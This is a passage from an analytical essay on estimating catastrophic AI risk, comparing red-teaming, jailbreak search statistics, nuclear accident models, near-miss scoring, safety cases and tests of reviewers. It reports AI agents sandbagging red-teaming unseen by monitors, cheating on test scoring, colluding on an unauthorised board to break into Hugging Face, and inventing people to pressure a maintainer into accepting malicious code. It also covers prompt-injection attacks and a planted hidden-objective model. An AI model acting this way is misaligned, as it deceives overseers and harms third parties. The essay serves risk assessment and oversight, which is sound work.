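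UK AISI got quite different results for the GPT-5.6 family. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation, writes that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The institute had much more access than an ordinary user and tested pre-launch versions, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much finding no failures depends on who is searching.

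Capture-recapture, another method, borrowed from ecology, estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so its detection rate is about 60%, and the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain unfound.

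Capture-recapture works only if the teams don't share blind spots. If both look in the same easy places, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low. Timm and colleagues saw signs of this problem when their expert-guided attacks succeeded far more often than random ones, but mostly against the same models and in the same fields (rank correlation 0.93). They concluded that the expert had exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new ones. The method also fails for the best-defended systems, because if neither team finds anything, the formula divides zero by zero.

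Testers can instead record how long it takes to find each failure. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. If these are average times and jailbreaks are found at a constant rate, a one-hour search would find one 99.8% of the time in the first model but only 13% of the time in the second. As safeguards improve, a failed search of the same length becomes weaker evidence, and developers need longer searches to support the same claim.

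Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The jailbreak is still good evidence about the version tested, but there is much less evidence about the updated one.

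Bounties give a rough idea of how much effort goes into a search. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, the prize would pay for 125 hours of work. But an expert who expects only a one in ten chance of winning has reason to spend no more than 12.5 hours. An unclaimed prize therefore shows only that nobody who wanted the money found a jailbreak with that little work. A larger reward attracts more effort, and OpenAI has raised its top reward for security flaws to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But a person planning mass murder isn't working for the prize, and may spend more hours than it would justify.

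Some people who find jailbreaks may also keep quiet. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. A developer may receive few reports because its safeguards are strong or because researchers are afraid to report what they find.

AI systems now do much of the searching. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated red-teaming for GPT-5.6, far more searching than any human team could do. But an AI searcher may also find nothing because it is holding back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on this kind of work and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Anyone who relies on a clean result from an AI searcher therefore needs evidence that it was trying. Testing whether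 it reports deliberately planted flaws would help, unless it could recognise that they were planted.

### Why an attack's success rate is not a probability of harm

Public contests produce far more failures than any single company's red team. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, across 22 models. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest, updated for AI agents, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

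About 3.4% of the attempts in the earlier contest succeeded. Yet the contest's attacks made models break 20% to 60% of the rules tested within one query, and most models broke nearly all of them within ten. These numbers can all be right, because they depend on which attacks people try and how often. None of them estimates how often an agent breaks its rules in ordinary use.

Red-teaming, like importance sampling and subset simulation, concentrates on failures. Users of those two methods can correct for this when they estimate how often failures occur, but a red-teamer who spends a week devising a prompt cannot, because nobody knows how likely an ordinary user is to send it.

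Red-teamers are a closer match than ordinary users for people who would deliberately misuse a model. None of the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first trial succeeded, which gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the success rate per person if each tester counts as one serious attempt. In the public trial, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. These rates apply only to people with the testers' skills, incentives and feedback, and they assume that nobody copies a method that has already worked.

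Success rates are more useful for comparing systems under the same attacks. OpenAI reports that 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's earlier contests, with up to 15 attempts in each scenario, had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, and an attacker could plausibly use this method to turn an agent against a power grid. This is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. But contestants devised the attacks against older models, so new attacks aimed at Astra might succeed more often.

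### The charge of security theater

The best-known critique of red-teaming is that companies and governments use it to reassure people. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined the research literature and six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what the results should decide. Only half of the exercises had led to public examples of the harmful behaviour found. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater".

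Their most damaging finding is that some testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone completely untested. In the earlier calculation, such an exercise could have a detection rate of 90% for insults and close to zero for help with a pathogen. A report that gave only the total hours of testing would not show this difference.

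*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, accepts that some scepticism is healthy. In response, it proposes imitating real attacks on whole products instead of testing models in isolation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) agrees that the usual focus on flaws in models is too narrow, and treats red-teaming as a small part of a larger set of tools.

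This critique doesn't fit the exercises that found serious flaws. UK AISI's searches found specific weaknesses for developers to repair, and its experts later needed hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended systems. Anthropic's public trial also did little to reassure anyone, because it ended with a universal jailbreak that the company itself announced. The critique is strongest when a search finds no failures and the report doesn't explain how the search was done.

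Feffer and colleagues propose questions that such an account should answer, including which version the testers attacked, which harm they were looking for, whether their resources matched a real adversary's and what level of risk would have been acceptable. Sharma and colleagues answered many of these questions for the first trial by publishing the hours, the rewards, the scoring and the refusal rate. FAR.AI avoids the problem by claiming less. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails their minimum standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but that passing doesn't guarantee that a model is secure.

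## Accident models, near misses and expert estimates

A red team can show that one safeguard fails, but a catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong together. Many of these happen separately often enough to measure, so engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen by breaking it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. The nuclear industry has done this for fifty years, long enough to compare some of its estimates with what happened.

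### Multiplying along a chain

Engineers model accidents with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces it back to its possible causes. If the failure needs several independent causes at once, its probability is the product of theirs. If either of two independent causes, A or B, is enough, its probability is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

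Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent, and about once in ten years the agent attempts something that could black out the region. People die only if three safeguards then fail.

| Safeguard | How it fails | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Network barrier | The agent reaches the grid's controls | 1% |
| Monitoring | The software misses the attempt (4%), or staff see the alarm too late (1%) | 5% |
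| Manual recovery | Operators can't restore power in time | 2% |

The yearly chance of the disaster is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000001

No company could confirm a rate of one in a million a year by waiting for accidents. But staff could test the network barrier 300 times in a few weeks. If it never failed, they could conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it fails no more than 1% of the time.

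Suppose instead that all three safeguards rely on the same login system. In one attempt in 1,000, a fault in that system opens the barrier, silences the monitor and locks the operators out. The yearly chance of disaster rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate. Halving each safeguard's own failure rate would now lower the total by less than 1%. An agent might also target the login system deliberately, and it would then fail in more than one attempt in 1,000.

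Engineers have made the mistake of treating failures as independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million a year, by multiplying the failure rates of three subsystems that would each fail once in a hundred years. Raju also considers Fukushima in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

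### Fifty years of reactor estimates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gave the first full estimate of accident risk for commercial reactors. About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on it for three years. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American reactors of the same types had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 a year. Nearly all of the estimate therefore came from the study's fault trees and event trees. Rasmussen's team admitted that it couldn't prove it had included every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that it had missed an important one.

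A review committee praised the study's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", according to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC disowned the study's executive summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Whether or not its numerical estimate was sound, the study was a good guide to how a core might melt.

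The estimate of one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years looks too low. The world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, and Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in that time, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years. Three of the eight happened together at Fukushima, and counting those as one leaves six. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000.

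This comparison is a little unfair, because the study covered only the water-cooled designs used in the United States, and Chernobyl and two French accidents involved quite different reactors. Without them, the count is three, and the chance of three or more at the study's rate would be at most about 4%. That is still evidence against the estimate, but much weaker. Before the accidents at Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima, *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, compared the prediction with American, worldwide and US Navy experience and concluded that the prediction couldn't be an underestimate.

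Manufacturers now claim far lower rates. Areva's figure for its European Pressurised Reactor is one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years. Confirming that from an accident-free record would take about 4.2 million reactor-years, or more than 9,000 years for a fleet of 450 reactors. Raju argues that the accident record rules out rates this low, even if safety has improved a lot over time. This is a strong reason to distrust very small numbers produced by this method, but not a way to measure the risk of a new design. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gets a similar historical rate from data up to 2021 and suggests that today's risk is significantly lower.

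### The chance that the model is wrong

Areva's figure is the risk only if its analysis is sound. In the example from Ord and colleagues, a claimed risk of one in a billion rises to about one in a million after allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 risk if it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Areva's analysis missed something important, and that in that case the reactor is only as safe as the historical average of 1 in 1,900. The overall risk is then about 1 in 37,000 a year, 38 times the official figure.

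According to Ord and colleagues, a risk estimate can be wrong because the theory is inadequate, the model leaves out something that matters, or someone miscalculated. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one error in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. At that rate, a fault tree with 100 calculations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, though many such errors would be harmless. For accident estimates, a flawed model is probably a bigger worry than miscalculation. General Electric multiplied correctly, but nobody had shown that the subsystems would fail independently.

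When someone claims a risk of one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower, although Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The electricity company with a one-in-a-million estimate would therefore learn more by looking for something like the shared login system than by refining the 5% for its monitoring.

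### Scoring near misses

The committee that criticised the Reactor Safety Study also wanted the NRC to learn more from what happened at working reactors. In 1979 the NRC set up a programme to study precursors, events that complete part of the chain leading to a catastrophe without reaching it. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts enter the event into an accident model as something that has already happened, then calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. If equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the risk of core damage while it lasted. An event that scores at least one in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least one in a thousand is a significant precursor.

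In the electricity company's case, an agent that got through the network barrier but no further would score 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, before allowing for shared causes.

The highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors is 40%. In March 1975, at Browns Ferry in Alabama, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables that controlled two reactors. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an incident that later scored 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the operators didn't recover soon enough to save the core.

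Analysts can also combine the scores into an overall accident rate. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first review found 169 precursors in about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They implied a rate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. Precursors were about as frequent in 1980 and 1981, but less serious.

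| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years |
| US precursors, 1969–79 | 1 in about 430 |
| US precursors, 1980–81 | 1 in about 6,300 |
| Accidents worldwide to 2012, counting Fukushima as three | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Accidents worldwide to 2012, counting Fukushima as one | 1 in about 2,500 |
| Areva's analysis of its new reactor | 1 in about 1.4 million |

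The precursor estimates are also only rough guides, because each score still depends on a model of the steps that didn't happen. The early models were crude, with one set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types. Even the later models didn't fit every event. In 1990 analysts scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. But a near miss does replace part of the calculation with observed events, and the closer it came to disaster, the fewer steps have to be modelled.

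The number of near misses is not very informative without their risk scores. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, first estimated the core-melt rate from operating experience, including near misses. They then updated it with the Reactor Safety Study's figure, which they treated as the estimate of one expert whose credibility was uncertain. This seems the right way to treat any accident model, including those for AI.

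### Accident models for AI

Ordinary fault trees work less well for AI than for reactors. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power system into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the tree.

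The alternative from Wisakanto and colleagues starts with a long list of hazards, organised by what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and whom it could affect. Assessors take one item at a time, suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace a path from the system to society, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Broad bands reflect the uncertainty in the estimates, but multiplying many of them together gives a very imprecise result. If the estimates for four steps are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 100.

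The most detailed figures so far are for cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, if 20 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these four factors by 50%, 20%, 40% and 20% respectively, the expected damage roughly triples.

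To estimate the real increases, Murray and colleagues linked the factors to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether AI can solve security problems. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), noted that no cybersecurity benchmark translated a score into a concrete threat, so experts had to supply the link. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty, each expert estimated every uncertain factor in a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The experts gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, discussed their answers with each other and estimated again. For each step of the attack, they estimated the chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded. This is better than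 assuming the steps are independent, though it could miss a cause shared by steps further apart.

For the other eight attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine attack models, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage. An AI that could solve every benchmark problem raised it considerably more. AI has advanced so much since then that the second case may now be more relevant. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

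### How good are the experts?

Nobody has compared these estimates with later attacks, so their accuracy is unknown. Murray and colleagues could only check whether the experts were consistent. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer no matter how hard the problems the AI could solve were.

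The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Their answers also varied less, perhaps only because all five simulated experts were versions of one model. Even close agreement with the human experts wouldn't show that either group's estimates were accurate.

Nuclear experts faced the same difficulty. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely a severe reactor accident was, and reported odds of around one in a million per reactor-year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

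*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that decision-makers can't avoid such rough estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but some estimates are easier to check than others. Ransomware attacks are common, so researchers could compare the experts' forecasts with several years of attacks and give more weight to the experts who were more accurate. A good record on ransomware would be some reason to trust an expert's estimate for a blackout, where no such comparison is possible.

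### Two near misses in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. According to a Spanish summary, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

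UK AISI's security team discovered the second incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

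| Barrier | Hugging Face break-in | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Failed | Failed, as one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents used |
| The models' own restraint | Failed in about 700 agents, though at least one refused | Failed in 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet restrictions and misuse filters | Did not prevent the attack | Testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters |
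| Monitoring | Did not stop an attack that lasted days | Raised the alarm late, after which staff stopped every run within an hour |
| The target's defences | Failed | Held, because the maintainer rejected the code |

The incident didn't test UK AISI's sandbox, which separated the agents from its other systems, because no agent tried to break out of it. The sandbox therefore shouldn't be counted among the barriers that held. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

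The Hugging Face break-in should change two parts of an accident estimate, how often agents start such break-ins and whether their failures are independent. Suppose one assessor expected a break-in once a year and another expected one every 100 years. A year with exactly one break-in is 37 times as likely under the first forecast. The break-in is also evidence against independence, because the message board gave the 700 agents a shared cause, and it isn't credible that they all chose the same target by chance in isolation. A developer that uses one AI agent to watch another should therefore be much less willing to multiply their failure rates, unless it can show that the two can't communicate.

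The UK AISI incident gives a rough rate for one model under unusual conditions. The rate was nine runs in 43, or 21%, but the nine weren't independent decisions, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. The rate can't be applied to ordinary use, when the developer's filters are on. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as people intend) needed such an instruction. An assessor should therefore give that training little credit as a separate safeguard until someone has tested it under similar pressure.

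A score like the NRC's would depend on the harm. If a maintainer accepted such code one time in 20, and everyone else then missed it one time in ten, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of reaching users, which is high enough to count as a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. To cause a blackout that kills people, the code would also have to reach a grid operator and get past the remaining safeguards, and nobody has good figures for those steps.

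After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. A log would be a first step towards a precursor programme. But US reactor operators must report safety failures by law, and the NRC permanently stations inspectors at every plant who would notice a missing report. AI companies have no resident inspectors, so if the log showed fewer incidents, an outsider couldn't tell whether agents were behaving better or companies were reporting less.

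## Independent review when there are no outcomes to check against

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence from accident models, capability tests and logs of near misses is good enough. Banks give that job to people who didn't build the model, and supervisors call their work "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if their pay and position don't depend on approving the model. They also need the skill to find its flaws and the authority to get them fixed. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC ask for expertise, independence and organisational standing, which are much the same requirements.

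The 2026 guidance also says that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, outcomes analysis "helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment". If a bank's economists raise a default estimate because they expect a recession, the next year's defaults show whether they were right. But if a developer judges that its model won't help anyone commit mass murder, and a reviewer agrees, a year in which it helps nobody do so is weak evidence that either of them judged well. Independence removes some bad reasons for approving a model, but it doesn't make the reviewer good at judging one, and the reviewer's record may not reveal poor judgement. A reviewer who approved 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, would still have an 82% chance that none of them caused one.

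### What a safety case contains

A safety case gives reviewers a specific argument to check. The developer breaks the main claim, that the system is safe enough, into narrower claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports it. A good case also includes the assumptions behind the argument and the doubts that remain.

Anthropic's reports on sabotage are among the closest published examples. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking harmful actions on their own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An agent that shut down a power grid on its own would roughly fit this description. The description excludes helping a novice make a biological weapon, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)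 notes that the pilot doesn't cover it.

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The report considered eight routes to a catastrophe and made four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed each claim.

| Anthropic's claim | A weakness METR found | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | The argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, though earlier stages of training might also produce such goals | Mostly agreed |
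| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour would count as evidence | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | The model may recognise artificial tests, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Much of the evidence was a survey of 16 employees | Agreed |

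METR accepted the overall conclusion despite its doubts about the third claim. This is reasonable if the claims back one another up, since a model that hid its goals would still need the ability to act on them. But one weakness can affect several parts of a case. METR thought Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes relied too much on the alignment assessment, so all three would be weaker if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

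### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Leveson prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers assume that the system can cause harm and try to work out how.

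The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel reached a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had earlier prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without properly checking it.

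The Nimrod case nominally had an independent reviewer, but people came to think the review hardly mattered, partly because the aircraft had flown safely for so long. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, and recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose a related approach for AI, where a separate group writes a risk case against the system and decision-makers read it alongside the safety case. This answers much of Leveson's objection if the second group has the time and access to make a serious attempt.

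### What a validator can still do

A reviewer can challenge a safety case one premise at a time. Bowman and colleagues had cited the ease of jailbreaking Claude Opus 4 as one sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence at all, because a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. A reviewer can raise such an objection just by reading the argument for gaps, without new data or a catastrophe.

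Repeating the most important tests with stronger elicitation can reveal more. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and treated its score as roughly the best the model could do. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

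Reviewers can also ask for predictions in advance, as METR did in 2025. Suppose a developer makes 20 predictions about a new model's test results, with 90% confidence in each, and only 14 come true. If that confidence were justified and the predictions were independent, there would be only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer right. This is outcomes analysis of the developer's judgement, using results that can safely occur. It doesn't show how well the developer judges the risk of a catastrophe, but a developer that is badly wrong about test results deserves less trust about that risk too.

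It also helps to decide beforehand what evidence would change the verdict. METR asked Anthropic to identify the findings on which its conclusion depended. A company that hasn't done this can dismiss each piece of misbehaviour as minor when it appears. A reviewer assessing an agent at an electricity company might specify that a single unauthorised attempt to reach the grid's controls in 10,000 simulated shifts would end the approval.

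A reviewer's most practical power is to approve a narrower use, as banks can for a model they haven't finished validating. A reviewer could let the agent read data from the grid but not operate any switches. METR wanted Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 to include the condition that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. For biology, a developer can restrict the most dangerous help to researchers it has vetted. It is much easier to check what a model can reach or who can use it than to check what it will do.

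### Testing reviewers on planted faults

Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a reviewer was right, but testers can plant faults and check whether the reviewer finds them, as they do with red teams. This back-tests the reviewer rather than the model. The testers know the right answer, can repeat the exercise, and harm nobody if the reviewer misses a fault.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers gave a model the hidden goal of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal its goal. The model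 went on to exploit others that this second round hadn't covered.

Four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, tools that pick out concepts active inside a network. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and didn't find it.

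Three successes out of four suggest a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams were also looking for the same fault and knew they were taking part in an exercise. The difference in access is more informative, but only one team lacked full access, which is too few to establish how much access matters.

METR was not persuaded by such results as evidence about real models. The planted behaviour was broad, common, easy to trigger and surprising, so it would have been odd if auditors with the training data had missed it. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or subtler misalignment, which the exercise hardly tested. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's choice of faults, and testers can answer it by planting faults that are harder to find.

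Later exercises have had weaker results. Bricken and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. An agent working alone found the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In the UK AISI exercise on sandbagging, the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

A proper test must also include systems with no planted fault, because a reviewer who rejected everything would never miss a fault. Suppose a team approves 90% of sound systems and 20% of flawed ones. Its approval is 4.5 times as likely for a sound system as for a flawed one, so it raises an assessor's confidence that a system is sound from 50% to 82%. If the team approved every system, its approval would leave that confidence at 50%.

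To show with 95% confidence that a review team finds at least 90% of some kind of fault, testers need the team to succeed in 29 trials in a row. That could take a long time, since METR's 2025 review alone took about ten weeks.

| Detection rate to be shown | Planted faults found without a miss | Time for one team at ten weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 29 | 5.6 years |
| 95% | 59 | 11 years |
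| 99% | 299 | 58 years |

Testers therefore can't measure full reviews this way, but they can measure parts of a review. They could delete a failed run from a table, misstate a survey result or insert a circular step in an argument, then give the document to reviewers for a day. Planting ten faults in one document would be quicker. But a reviewer who finds one may be more likely to find the others, so the ten wouldn't count as independent trials.

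Monitors and filters are easier to test because they make thousands of decisions a day. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second such report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. If the classifiers were letting through requests they should have blocked, planting one such request every day might have revealed this in the first week. METR had already recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors on deliberately misaligned models and on incidents that people had identified.

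### What outside reviewers have found

METR's three published reviews of Anthropic's arguments give an idea of what a capable outsider can do.

| Subject of the review | Timing | Access beyond the public report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers, one private staff interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
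| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Published in May 2026 | Additional unpublished material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |

In the first review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't taught the model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do so was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't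 directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

During that review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, partly because Anthropic corrected its report. It is less clear whether the corrections made the models safer. METR's recommendations about monitoring and training could make them safer, but only if Anthropic adopted them.

The Opus 4.6 review found a problem with the staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In the original answers, three had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR worried that being singled out had put pressure on them.

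METR (2026) was more critical of the case on automated research. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) still found the support inadequate after Anthropic's revisions.

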